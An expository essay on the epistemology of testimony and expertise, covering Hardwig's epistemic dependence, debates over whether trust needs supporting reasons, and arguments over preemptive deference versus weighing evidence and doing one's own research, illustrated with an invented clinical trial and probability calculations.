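# When an outsider to a field can justifiably draw conclusions from its research

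## What an outsider depends on

People learn most of what they believe about medicine, physics or the climate from someone else. Epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and the grounds for belief, long concentrated on what a person can find out alone. Many philosophers began to work on what people learn from one another only in recent decades. Research is a hard case because few people who hear of a finding can check it. An outsider is someone without the training to do research in a field or to assess it fully. This includes most of the public, as well as a particle physicist who reads a paper on heart disease.

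In a hypothetical trial, researchers gave a new treatment to one group of patients and a placebo to another, and they report that the treated patients did better. Nobody has run a second trial. A reader with no medical training reads the report and wants to know whether the treatment works.

The reader has only testimony, which is someone's statement that something is so, taken as a reason to believe it. The patients' records and the statistical analysis stay with the researchers. These are first-order evidence, meaning evidence about the question itself rather than about who is reliable. Philosophers call the reader's position epistemic dependence, because the grounds for the reader's belief rest on evidence that somebody else holds. The belief may still be justified, meaning held on good enough grounds, whether or not it turns out true. Someone can justifiably believe in a treatment that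 later proves useless, and a lucky guess that a treatment works is unjustified even if it does.

How far a piece of evidence should move a belief is a matter of simple arithmetic. Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so a 20 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, and it multiplies the odds. Suppose that one in five treatments at this stage works, and that a trial like this one yields a favourable report 80 per cent of the time when the treatment works and 5 per cent of the time when it does not. The likelihood ratio is 80/5, or 16, and the sum is

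1/4 × 16 = 4,

which means odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80 per cent. But the 5 per cent holds only if the researchers ran the trial as they describe it and reported it honestly. If they would have announced a success whatever happened, the report is as probable for a useless treatment as for a good one, the ratio is 1, and the odds stay where they were. The reader has to take the quality of the trial on someone's word as well as its result.

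### Hardwig's argument

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, begins by listing things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He can imagine getting the evidence for any one of these beliefs but not for all of them, because there is too much of it and much of it is accessible only to people with long training.

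Hardwig's argument uses two people, A and B, and a claim, p. A has good reasons to believe p, and those reasons are evidence, by which Hardwig means anything that counts toward establishing that p is true. B has no such evidence, but may have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p, for instance because B has grounds for thinking A did the necessary inquiry. Hardwig argues that B then has good reasons to believe p. In the invented case, A is the researcher, B is the reader and p is the claim that the treatment works.

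Hardwig then claims that B's reasons are evidence only that A knows what A is talking about, not evidence for p. His first ground is that the case for p gets no stronger when B learns of A's evidence. His second is that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who holds the evidence, because nobody can establish a truth by finding out what other people believe. In a footnote he adds the case of two experts who disagree, A with evidence for p and C with evidence against it. If B believes p only because A does, A's reasons carry weight against C's but B's do not.

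This looks wrong by the arithmetic above. A competent researcher is more likely to announce that a treatment works if it does than if it doesn't, so the announcement has a likelihood ratio above 1 and should raise B's odds. Hardwig's grounds support a narrower claim, that testimony can properly change the belief of someone who lacks the data without adding to the total evidence. A colleague who already has all of A's data learns nothing more about the treatment from hearing that A believes in it, and a thousand readers who take A's word add nothing to A's case. Hardwig left room for this reading when he wrote that the dispute depends on how to clarify the concept of evidence, and that most of his argument needs only the premise that B's reasons depend logically on A's.

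The dependence can go deep. Hardwig describes an outsider, whom he calls the layman, who meets four conditions:

1. B has not performed the inquiry that would supply the evidence for p.
2. B is not competent to perform it, and perhaps could never become competent.
3. B cannot assess the merits of the evidence that A's inquiry produced.
4. B may not even understand that evidence or how it supports p.

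He counts himself among these outsiders. He could follow a study of how mass media affect voters but could not judge its quality, and after struggling unsuccessfully with first-year calculus, he doubts that he could ever obtain the evidence for relativity. He argues that B's belief can be rationally justified even when all four conditions hold. Otherwise, a very large share of the beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew, which he takes to be absurd. This argument establishes that some dependence of this kind must be rational, but it doesn't identify which cases are.

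Much then depends on who counts as an expert. Hardwig defines experts by their sustained and systematic inquiry rather than by the truth of their views, since it is often impossible to say whose views are true. He says that experts' views are less likely to be mistaken than an inexpert opinion whenever such inquiry is both necessary and effective for settling the question. The requirement that the inquiry be effective is important, because people can study a subject for decades by methods that do not work, and an outsider who meets the third and fourth conditions is badly placed to notice.

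Hardwig then argues against an old ideal, which he finds in Kant's maxim that one should think for oneself. Someone who tried to do so about everything would end up with crude and untested beliefs. Checking up on experts does not restore independence either. A patient who asks another doctor about a cardiologist depends on that doctor's grounds for vouching for the cardiologist, as well as on the cardiologist's grounds for the original claim. An outsider may raise a devastating objection, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether it is devastating. Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. He says, for example, that a patient whose doctors disagree should not diagnose himself, even after reading up on the illness.

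Hardwig grants that an outsider may rationally refuse to defer on the ground that the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Such personal objections matter more coming from an outsider than from a fellow specialist, who can ignore the motive and test the argument. Where the best experts disagree, the outsider has to suspend belief or believe on admittedly non-rational grounds. Hardwig also grants that an outsider can do everything right and still fall for a false claim to expertise.

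### A result that no one person could check

Experts are in much the same position inside their own fields. Hardwig's example is a 1983 article in *Physical Review Letters* on the production of charmed particles, which are short-lived particles that contain a charm quark. The article is three and a half pages long and has 99 authors. William Bugg of the University of Tennessee, a co-author, described the work to Hardwig. Making the equipment and improving the accelerator at Stanford took about 50 person-years. Around 50 physicists then spent perhaps 50 more person-years collecting the data. Five groups in different regions shared the analysis, examining more than two million pictures and measuring 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 charm events. One group spent about 60 person-years analyzing its share, which was about a third of the data.

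Hardwig writes that many of the authors will not know how a given number in their own article was reached. All of them were experimentalists, so none could revise the theory if the result called for it. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither experimentalists nor theorists could have designed and built the equipment. A single physicist with enough skill and a long enough life to do all of this would have had no reason to try, since Bugg expected another group to have a considerably better measurement within three years. Hardwig admits that the case is extreme, though not by the standards of particle physics. Of 42 articles on elementary particles and fields that the journal published in three months of 1983, only five had a single author.

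A clinical trial has the same structure on a smaller scale. Hardwig uses letters for the people in the structure, and they fit the people in the invented trial. A, who ran the draw, knows that chance alone decided which patients got the treatment. C takes A's word for that, knows that a fair draw makes two groups alike except for chance differences, and concludes that these groups were alike. B, who works in the laboratory, knows that the measurements of the patients' health are sound. D, who leads the trial, accepts what B and C say and reasons that if both are right, the better results came from the treatment. E, the reader, learns this from D. Nobody in this chain has all the evidence; D, for example, did not watch the draw or calibrate the machines. This raises the question of whether anyone knows that the treatment worked.

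Hardwig sees two acceptable answers. One is that D and E know it vicariously, because a person can know something without having the evidence for it, and perhaps without fully understanding it. The other is that the community of A, B, C, D and E knows it but no individual does, so D may say "we know" but not "I know". Hardwig suspects that philosophers will find the community answer easier to accept, because it preserves the old idea that a knower must understand what is known and have the evidence for it, although the knower need no longer be a person. He also mentions a third answer, that cooperative science never produces knowledge, but leaves it to others to defend. Philosophers have continued to discuss the community answer. Faulkner (2022), for example, in *Collective and extended knowledge*, cites Hardwig's paper for the argument that what individuals know can depend on what a collective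 knows.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives an example of how a group could have grounds for a claim before any of its members does. A United Nations population commission publishes a report on the Americas. One member has worked on the north, another on the centre and another on the south, and they have not shared their findings. The report contains a claim about all three regions together, which none of the members has grounds for believing until they read it.

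The choice between the two answers makes little practical difference to the reader of the trial. Under either answer, the belief is undermined if A botched the draw or B's laboratory mixed up its samples, and the reader is unlikely to learn of either mistake from the published report.

However, the people in the chain need not all believe what they pass on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Hardwig among those who hold that a hearer can come to know something from a speaker only if the speaker knows it too. The same entry describes Jennifer Lackey's counterexample, in which a creationist schoolteacher who has read the textbooks on evolution teaches their contents to her pupils without believing them. Lackey argues that the pupils come to know that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, although their teacher does not. If she is right, a press officer who privately doubts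 the trial can still pass on what the researchers know. Someone earlier in the chain must still have the evidence, as Hardwig said, but the people in between may only need to pass the claim on accurately.

In *Science Without Trust*, a reply to Hardwig, Machery (2025) accepts that scientists have to use one another's work but denies that they have to trust one another. To trust a colleague's report, in Machery's sense, is to think and act on the assumption that the colleague has good reasons for it. To rely on it is to assume only that the colleague is able to report on the basis of good reasons and is trying to. Machery compares this to baseball. The best single-season batting average since 1941 is .394, so even the best hitter fails more often than not. A manager who knows this does not trust him to hit the ball, but still puts him in the line-up. In the same way, a laboratory head who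 has discovered that a junior colleague invented data can go on working with others, provided she chooses them by real signs of competence and honest intent.

Reliance in this sense is weaker than trust, because someone who merely relies on a report believes only that it might be true. That may be enough for a scientist whose next experiment will reveal a mistake. Machery's argument leaves out the public, and reliance would be less useful to an outsider. A person deciding whether to take a treatment wants to know how likely it is to work and may get no later chance to catch the error. Odds help somewhat, because they allow any degree of confidence between "might be true" and full acceptance. The signs of competence that Machery asks for would raise or lower that confidence.

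### Whether a speaker's word needs support

Hardwig's formula requires B to have good reasons for believing that A has good reasons. Philosophers dispute where B could get these reasons and whether B needs them at all. Both sides agree that testimony is an important source of knowledge, as Gelfert (2018) points out in *Testimony*, but they disagree about how and when people learn from it.

The older position goes back to Hume's *Of Miracles* (1748). Hume argued that reason cannot discover in advance a connection between any two things, including a report and the fact it reports. People believe witnesses because experience has shown that reports usually match the facts. They also learn from experience to doubt testimony when witnesses contradict one another, are few or of doubtful character, have an interest in what they affirm, or speak with hesitation or too much vehemence. The more unusual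 the fact, the better the testimony has to be. Hume's example is an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts of frost and who, in Hume's view, reasoned justly although he was wrong. The same principle follows from the arithmetic of odds. A report with a likelihood ratio of 16 raises the odds that the invented treatment works from 1 to 4 up to 4 to 1. If a miracle cure started at 1 to 99, the same report would raise its odds only to 16 to 99, a probability of about 14 per cent.

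Philosophers who follow Hume are called reductionists because they reduce the authority of testimony to that of perception, memory and inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines their view as requiring a hearer to have positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. Global reductionists want reasons for thinking that people in general tend to speak the truth. Critics reply that hardly anyone could collect them. If I check Alice's word by asking Bill, and Bill's by asking Carly, I am still relying on testimony, and I have neither the time nor the means to confirm much history or biology for myself. Critics add that testimony in general is too varied to have one level of reliability, since people report their taste in music far more accurately than they report on politics. Local reductionists avoid the regress by asking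 only for reasons to believe a particular speaker on a particular occasion. But small children have no such reasons about their parents, and a traveller who asks a stranger the way to the hotel has almost none, yet both seem justified in believing what they hear.

These difficulties lead the other camp to make trust the default. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) presents the two leading versions of this view. Under Tyler Burge's Acceptance Principle, a person is entitled to accept anything that is presented as true and that they can understand, unless there are stronger reasons not to. Richard Foley holds that it is reasonable to give other people's opinions "fundamental authority", which means letting them influence us even when we have no special information that they are reliable. He argues that we trust our own faculties without being able to prove them sound, and that other people are much like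 us, so it is reasonable to trust them too. *Epistemic trust in oneself and others*, an Oxford book chapter, rejects this inference from self-trust and holds that only observation can establish which people deserve trust and in what circumstances.

Burge thinks that his principle holds a priori, meaning that reason alone can establish it. His argument starts from the idea that an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational being behind it. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, accepts the principle for the sake of argument but finds that Burge's case for its a priori basis falls short. One difficulty is that a lie is as intelligible as an honest statement. On Graham's own account, the entitlement depends on whether people's word is reliable in normal conditions. A single lie therefore does not remove it, and a hearer keeps it even among habitual liars, as long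 as nothing has given the hearer cause for suspicion. This gives someone reading research little assurance, because they could keep the entitlement in full while reading a literature in which most of the findings are false.

The standard objection to default trust is that it justifies gullibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website, whom you would be entitled to believe if you had no reason for doubt. Some philosophers have tried compromises. Elizabeth Fricker once held that adults, but not children, need positive reasons to believe what they are told. Lackey holds that the hearer needs only enough reason to make acceptance not irrational, but that the speaker must also in fact be reliable.

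Goldman reads Hardwig as saying that a layperson's reliance on experts is blind. He objects that blind trust has no rational justification, so Hardwig returns to the scepticism he set out to reject. Hardwig's 1985 paper does contain a tension. Its formula requires B, the layperson, to have good reasons, but Hardwig also says that someone who does not know the expert's reasons is in no position to determine whether the person really is an expert.

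Goldman doubts that evidence for trusting people is as scarce as defenders of a default entitlement to trust suppose. Young children mostly hear adults talk about things in plain view, such as the cat or the toy under the piano. The children can see that the speaker sees these things too, so they might learn early that people usually talk about what they know. He does not press the point, because he thinks that what you learn about the speaker matters more, and can settle whether to believe them with or without a default entitlement. If a stranger in the street utters a sophisticated mathematical proposition, whether you should accept it depends on whether the stranger turns out to be a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old. Or suppose you are resting in a parked car with your eyes shut while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of passing cars. You have some reason to believe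 the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is blindfolded. A default entitlement also doesn't help when two experts contradict each other, since nobody can be entitled to believe both.

This seems the right emphasis for research. Readers of a trial almost always know something about where it came from, and both camps agree that they must take it into account. Strict reductionists, however, require reasons that don't themselves rest on testimony, and most outsiders can't supply enough of them. Readers learn about a researcher's degree, the journal's standing and the good opinion of colleagues through further testimony. Seeing antibiotics clear an infection or an eclipse arrive on time supports medicine or astronomy in general, but gives only weak support to one trial. Hardwig's chains from B through C to A consist of the second-hand reasons that strict reductionists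 rule out, which may be why the encyclopedia classes him with their opponents even though he demands good reasons. Goldman tries to find out which second-hand reasons a novice can obtain and how strong they are.

### People and instruments

An outsider depends on instruments as well as people. The physicists at Stanford depended on a bubble chamber, cameras and computers, and the researchers in the invented trial depend on laboratory machines and statistical software. According to *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (Freiman, 2023), Ernest Sosa thinks the two kinds of dependence are closely related, and treats language itself as an instrument through which we reach other minds. On his view, we can trust our senses without further justification because we have them by nature, but we need a rational basis for trusting anything we learn by other means, whether from a gauge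 or from a sentence. That basis is usually the source's record of having been right.

Most philosophers of testimony draw a sharper line between testimony and instrument readings. According to Freiman, they expect anyone who testifies to intend to convey something, to answer for its truth, and to be a fit object of trust. A fuel gauge meets none of these conditions, since the level of petrol moves the needle and the mechanism either works or has failed. Fricker even classes recorded announcements at railway stations as fake testimony, though they consist of grammatical sentences. Others, including Christopher Green, disagree. Green argues that beliefs from machines can have the same content and standing as beliefs from people, and that the hearer forms both by the same ability, so no separate category is needed. Freiman thinks chatbots fit neither category, since they produce sentences but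 are not persons.

People and instruments go wrong in different ways, so an outsider has different questions to ask about them. A blood analyser may be badly calibrated, but it has no stake in the result, and a technician can find the error by running a sample of known composition. A researcher can be innocently mistaken too, but can also lie, and a liar can work out what others are likely to check and make sure that it looks right. That is why Hardwig lets an outsider raise questions about interest and good faith. But people can also lose by being caught, which gives them a motive to be accurate that instruments lack. Hume counted the shame people feel when others detect them in a falsehood among the reasons for believing testimony at all.

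On the assurance view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces through Richard Moran, Edward Hinchman and others, a speaker who tells you something takes responsibility for its truth, and this guarantee helps to justify your belief in addition to the speaker's record. Lackey objects with the case of an eavesdropper. Your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn, who knows your friend as well as you do, overhears. Your friend has guaranteed nothing to Evelyn, yet her belief seems as well justified as yours. The reader of the trial is in Evelyn's position, since the researchers wrote for other specialists. If Lackey is right, this doesn't weaken the reader's justification as long as the reader knows as much about the researchers as the specialists do, but the reader usually knows much less.

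## Decide whether to defer or to weigh the evidence yourself

Suppose the reader of the invented trial asks a specialist in the disease, who has studied the report and believes the treatment works. The reader has doubts because a neighbour took the treatment and got worse. Deferring means adopting the specialist's view because the specialist holds it. Philosophers disagree about what the reader should do with the doubts. Preemptionists hold that the specialist's view should replace the reader's own reasons, while defenders of the total evidence view hold that the reader should treat it as one weighty reason and combine it with all the others.

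### The case for preemption

Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, developed the idea of preemption for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski extended it to belief in 2012. Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, retells Zagzebski's example of a driver at a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority may know that they are in a hurry or what a ticket would cost, but doesn't weigh these things in deciding to stop. Zagzebski thinks we should treat an authority's belief the same way. You may take someone as an authority when you judge, as well as you can, that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing that person than by working out the answer yourself. You then adopt the belief without relying on your own reasons.

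Raz's main argument, which Zagzebski adopts, is that if you know an expert is right more often than you are, you can match the expert's record only by following the expert every time. If you instead make up your own mind first and then give the expert's opinion some extra weight, you will be right as often as the expert in the cases where that weight changes your mind, but in the rest you will go wrong as often as before.

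For example, say the expert answers 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and you answer 60 per cent correctly, independently of each other. Out of 100 questions, you will disagree on about 42, and the expert will be right on about 36 of those. If you overrule the expert on 14 of the 42 without knowing which 14 to pick, you can expect to gain 2 correct answers and lose 12, which lowers your score from 90 to 80.

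Zagzebski also compares people with rats on a task where a light flashes green 75 per cent of the time and red otherwise, and the subject must predict the next flash. Rats choose green every time and score 75 per cent. People try to guess the red flashes, so they tend to predict green only 75 per cent of the time, which gives them 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5 per cent.

Lackey replies that nobody needs to set reasons aside to get these results. Someone who gives the expert's word so much weight that it always outweighs everything else will also follow the expert every time. She adds that other policies would do even better, such as following the expert except when you know that the expert is wrong. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, answers that a layperson can rarely know this. Following the expert except when you feel certain that the expert is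 wrong would be easier to apply, but laypeople are often certain of things that are false.

Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defend preemption without relying on track records. Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, argues roughly as follows:

1. The expert has normally considered all the evidence you have, along with much that you don't have, and is better at assessing it.
2. If you add your own reasons to the expert's verdict, you will end up at least slightly more or less confident than the expert.
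3. Your confidence will then differ from the level that, as far as you can tell, the whole body of evidence supports.
4. So your confidence will most likely be irrational.

He compares the expert's verdict to learning that a red lamp is shining on some objects that look red to you. Once you know about the lamp, the objects' looking red is no longer a reason to think they are red, however vivid the colour, though they could still be red. Philosophers call this kind of information an undercutting defeater.

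Grundmann attaches three conditions: you have no reason to believe that you hold relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on considerations from outside the field, or that the evidence allows more than one rational response. He also limits preemption to reasons that belong to the expert's field, so you can defer to a physicist about physics and still notice that the physicist's book contradicts itself.

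Arnon Keren, whose argument Jäger (2022) discusses in *Epistemic Authority*, holds that a speaker who tells you something invites you to trust her word. Accepting means you stop guarding against her being wrong, which you haven't done if you keep testing her word against your own reasons. Jäger answers that Keren describes what complete trust involves but doesn't establish when it is rational. Trust also comes in degrees, so you can trust a speaker to some extent and still do some checking.

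### What the choice changes in practice

The two positions are closer than the argument over them suggests. Take the 90 per cent expert and the 60 per cent outsider again, on questions where neither answer is more likely at the start. There are four possible outcomes. You are both right with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, only the expert is right with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, only you are right with probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, and you are both wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The expert is therefore right

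- when you disagree, with probability 0.36/0.42, or about 86 per cent;
- when you agree, with probability 0.54/0.58, or about 93 per cent.

A preemptionist stays at 90 per cent in both cases, while someone who weighs the total evidence moves to 86 per cent in one and 93 per cent in the other. Both always give the expert's answer, so both are right 90 per cent of the time. They differ only in confidence, and only slightly. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared gap between a person's confidence and the truth, so lower is better. The preemptionist scores 0.0900 and the person who weighs the evidence scores 0.0887.

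The expert's judgement has a likelihood ratio of 9, and yours has a ratio of 1.5. One outsider like you cannot outweigh the expert, but six who agree with one another can, because 1.5 to the sixth power is about 11. Grundmann accepts that if 1,000 laypeople, each right slightly more than half the time, all reach the same result in a calculation, their agreement outweighs an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time. This holds even if each layperson is right only 50.1 per cent of the time, which gives a combined ratio of about 55.

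But the 1,000 people must make their mistakes independently, and often they don't. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host then opens another door with no car behind it and lets the contestant switch to the remaining one. Switching raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, but in studies Grundmann cites, an average of 85 per cent of people refuse to switch. People who share that intuition make the same mistake, so asking 1,000 of them is little better than asking one.

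Misleading evidence may likewise mislead both you and the expert. Throughout the table, the expert is right on 90 per cent of questions and you are right on 60 per cent, but how often you are wrong on the questions the expert gets wrong varies.

| You are wrong when the expert is wrong | Expert is right when you disagree | Expert is right when you agree |
|---|---|---|
| never | 80% | 100% |
| 40% of the time (independent errors) | 86% | 93% |
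| 62.5% of the time | 90% | 90% |
| always | 100% | 86% |

In the third row, your opinion adds no information to the expert's, so preemption gives exactly the right answer. In the fourth, you share all the expert's mistakes and add your own, so when you agree with the expert, you should be slightly less confident in the answer than if you had never formed an opinion. The outsider in the first row catches every mistake the expert makes, but he also objects to many of the expert's correct answers. Because he can't tell which of his objections are right, even he should side with the expert when they disagree.

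This bears on Grundmann's first step. Your opinion can still be worth something when the expert already has your evidence. Two radiologists who read the same scan have the same evidence, but a second reading still helps if each makes mistakes that the other doesn't. Preemption is exactly right only if you can learn nothing from your own reading of the evidence about where the expert may have made a mistake. That is plausible for someone looking at a statistical analysis they can't follow, but much less so for a scientist from a neighbouring field.

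### Corrupt authorities, missed reasons and lost grounds

The calculation assumes that you know how reliable the expert is. Lackey's most serious objections concern people who are wrong about this. Someone raised among white supremacists may judge, as carefully as she can, that the group's leaders are better guides than her own reasoning, because she is judging with beliefs the group gave her. Under Zagzebski's conditions, it would be rational for her to believe the leaders. Lackey also imagines a churchgoer whose pastor, a trusted moral authority, tells her that women are morally inferior to men. To defer to him, she would have to set aside everything else she knows about men and women.

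Zagzebski answers that someone who makes an outrageous claim can lose their authority. Her example is a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. Lackey asks how you could recognise the advice as outrageous if you aren't allowed to use the reasons that make it so. Grundmann agrees that Zagzebski's answer fails, since a reason with no weight can't overturn anything. He relies on reasons from outside the field. For example, if doctors ever prescribed that many pills, you would probably have heard of it, so other doctors must disagree with yours. He considers eight outrageous claims and finds that outside reasons are enough to reject six. The other two are the doctor's and a pastor's, if their listeners live in isolated communities and have never heard from other experts. He accepts that it would be rational for those listeners to believe them.

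This is a serious drawback, but Grundmann accepts it because he thinks that seeming absurd is a poor guide to being false. If you added 12 metres to a rope tied tightly round the equator, it would stand about 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round (12 divided by 2π), though most people expect almost no gap. An outsider who rejected whatever seemed absurd would reject this result, along with much of modern physics.

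Jäger points out that Lackey's objection works only if an authority is anyone you believe to be one. If an authority must actually be better placed than you to find the truth, then racist leaders are not authorities and nobody has to defer to them. He admits that this doesn't help the people who need help, those who have picked the wrong authority.

In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey later added the example of an American gynaecologist who used his expertise to assault thousands of patients over 30 years. If such a doctor tells a patient that what he is doing is standard practice, preemption seems to require her to believe him, because standard practice in gynaecology is a question for gynaecologists. Hexsel replies that preemption applies only to what an expert believes, and the patient has plenty of reason to think he is lying. The reply seems right, and it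 fits Hardwig's point that outsiders may challenge an expert's honesty. But it also means that an outsider has to judge the expert's sincerity for herself before preemption applies.

An honest expert may still have missed something. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot had to plan a long flight. He calculated carefully and chose a route at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly a different route at 5,500 feet, gave no reasons and took off. Bocheński followed him. Jäger suspects that Bocheński had good reasons that the instructor didn't know.

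Constantin and Grundmann hold that a question falls outside an expert's field of authority when a layperson's method for answering it is at least as good as the expert's. If an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight and you see a clear sky with no comet, you may rely on what you see. Jäger objects that the astronomer would then also lose authority over the question if you did see the comet, and it would be odd for astronomers to lose their authority by being proved right. The objection is fair, but it concerns how to describe the case, since everyone agrees that you should look at the sky.

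Hicks (2023), in *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy*, gives a more troubling example. During the AIDS crisis, members of the activist group ACT UP, most of whom had no scientific training, challenged public health authorities and became experts themselves. Hicks notes that people in the affected communities often knew things about living with the disease that the authorities did not. A preemptionist can say that the authorities had missed relevant evidence, so the activists had no duty to defer. Hicks replies that the theory then gives no guidance in the cases where outsiders need it. This objection seems a little too strong, since Grundmann does tell outsiders to keep any reasons they think the expert lacks, though he doesn't tell them how to find out what the expert lacks.

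The last objection concerns readers who already agree with the expert. Suppose a reader has a good reason to think that the treatment works, and then hears that the specialist thinks so too. Under preemption, the reader would have to stop relying on that reason and rely only on the specialist's word. Jäger regards this as a step backwards. Katherine Dormandy argues, in Jäger's summary, that the two reasons together support the belief better than the specialist's word alone. Preemptionists reply that the specialist has probably used the reader's reason already, so the reader would be counting it twice. Which side is right depends on which row of the table applies to the reader. With independent errors, agreement raises 90 per cent to 93, and in the third row it adds nothing.

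If the specialist turns out to be a fraud, a reader following preemption still has the old reason and can go back to it. But Lackey points out that someone who has relied on one authority for years will have seen no need to collect other evidence or listen to opposing views, and so may have very little to go back to.

### The expert as adviser

Lackey proposes instead that we treat experts as advisers, like expert witnesses at a trial. Jurors don't have to believe an expert witness. They hear experts from both sides and weigh the testimony with the rest of the evidence. Advisers should also be able to explain their advice. In one of Lackey's examples, an oncologist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, relying entirely on the word of a competent colleague who gave her no details. The oncologist may well know that the diagnosis is right, but Lackey thinks she is in no position to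 assert it as an expert because she can't answer questions about it.

Treating experts as advisers helps outsiders because they can ask for reasons and mention cases they know about, such as the neighbour who got worse. Lackey also claims that it makes experts easier to identify when they disagree. Even if you can't tell which of two experts is more reliable, you can tell which one explains the issues more clearly and listens better. These are good qualities in an adviser, but a salesman can have them too, and they help an outsider reach the truth only if the better explainers are also right more often. Lackey accepts that an expert must also be reliable, but the outsider still has to find out in some other way whether an expert is.

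Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, suggests that preemption may sometimes be right even if it is wrong as a general rule. A perfect reasoner could give great weight to the expert's word and a little to their own assessment. Real people tend to overrate their own judgment, so they may do better to leave it out. Worsnip finds this most convincing for people who are not competent to assess the evidence at all, such as someone without technical training who tries to work out from climate data whether humans are warming the planet. Such a person goes about it the wrong way even if they reach the right answer. He also thinks it isn't irrational to ignore evidence you can't evaluate.

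### Levy's case against doing your own research

Many people reject this advice. In *Do Your Own Research*, Ballantyne, Celniker and Dunning (2022) examine the slogan of that name, which has spread on social media over the past decade or so. They treat it mainly as a method for forming beliefs, in which you know that experts have answered a question but insist on reaching your own answer without relying on theirs. The earliest user they know of is Milton William Cooper, an American conspiracy theorist who told his audience to believe nothing until they could prove it by their own research. They speculate that the idea descends from Descartes and other early modern philosophers who urged people to think for themselves. They also describe how people use the slogan in arguments to spread a claim without asserting it, for example by saying that some people link vaccines to cancer and telling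 the listener to look into it.

In *Do your own research!*, Levy (2022) cites evidence that many people who use the slogan do carry out research, but thinks their research is part of the problem. Members of a large conspiracy forum spend a good deal of time discussing what counts as evidence. Some online groups that opposed mask rules during the Covid-19 pandemic banned links to outsiders' interpretations of the figures and held tutorials on analysing the raw data.

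Grundmann argues that lay research on expert topics endangers knowledge in two ways. First, it tends to produce false beliefs, because plausible but misleading material is plentiful and only people with the right training can sort it. His example is the collapse of the World Trade Center towers, which took 14 to 16 seconds, while an object dropped from the top would have taken 9. Both numbers are right, but to many laypeople the difference looks too small for a building to have fallen without explosives. Experts have run simulations and found that a time like the real one was to be expected. Second, people whose research leads them to the truth will have met many counterarguments that they can't answer, and this can leave their true belief unjustified.

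Levy's view applies to scientists too, because he thinks expertise is so narrow that a cognitive neuroscientist often can't assess a claim in developmental neuroscience.

He does allow what he calls shallow research, which means consulting sources that you have good reason to think reliable and that specialists or journalists have written for outsiders. In his example, someone unsure about the claims of the Holocaust denier David Irving can read a popular book by the historian Richard Evans, or the Wikipedia article on Irving. The reader does this to find out whom to believe, and assumes throughout that Evans has his facts broadly right. Searching the German archives for evidence would be deep research. For the reader of the invented trial, shallow research might mean looking up what a medical society says about the treatment, and deep research would mean reanalysing the patients' records.

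Levy thinks deep research is still worth doing if the aim is to understand the subject and not to settle who is right. He compares it to a school experiment on Hooke's law, the law that a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it. When a pupil's measurements don't fit, nobody concludes that the law is false. Likewise, an outsider who looks into vaccines should treat a conflict with the experts as a sign that the inquiry has gone wrong. Levy adds that many varied failures can eventually count against the experts, though he can't say how many. The variety matters because a pupil who repeats the experiment with the same faulty spring learns nothing new.

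Winokur (2025) points out in *Inquiring for yourself for others* that novices who inquire well can also benefit other people. People who watch them can learn the general skills they use, such as asking whether there is any evidence for a step in an argument.

### How far the case for deference goes

Levy first wrote that deferring to an expert consensus is a reliable way to acquire knowledge. A reviewer pointed to the replication crisis, in which researchers repeated many published studies in several sciences and failed to get the same results. Levy then claimed only that deference is more reliable than doing your own research. He accepts that experts in those sciences had genuine knowledge much less often than one would like, and that some findings that now look sound will probably be overturned too.

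This concession matters more than Levy allows. He compares deferring with relying on yourself, but an outsider can also suspend judgment. If experts in some field are right 55 per cent of the time and you are right 50 per cent of the time, you do better by deferring, but you still have almost no reason to believe what they tell you. The replication crisis gives outsiders grounds for holding the specialist's conclusion less firmly, but not for trusting their own analysis of a trial.

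In *Bad Beliefs*, Levy makes the stronger claim that people who defer uncritically to their own community's authorities are generally rational, even when those authorities deny climate change or teach that the earth is a few thousand years old. He reasons that human knowledge builds up over generations because people copy one another without checking. In *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, Simpson and Handfield (2025) agree with Levy that improving the information people receive is more useful than lecturing them on critical thinking, but they object that copying only your own group can cut you off from knowledge. Levy himself mentions nineteenth-century colonial explorers who dismissed what indigenous people told them about food and so missed knowledge that could have saved their lives. The explorers had relied on other people's word for their navigation and much else, so their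 mistake was in choosing whom to believe. Simpson and Handfield argue that to separate good deference from bad, Levy needs the critical standards that he tells individuals to do without.

This objection applies less to the article on lay research, because shallow research includes comparing credentials and looking for a consensus. But shallow research works only where the mainstream sources are sound. Levy concedes that someone with true beliefs about climate change could lose them by reading the opinion pages of the *Wall Street Journal*. He sees no reason to expect deeper research to do better in such conditions.

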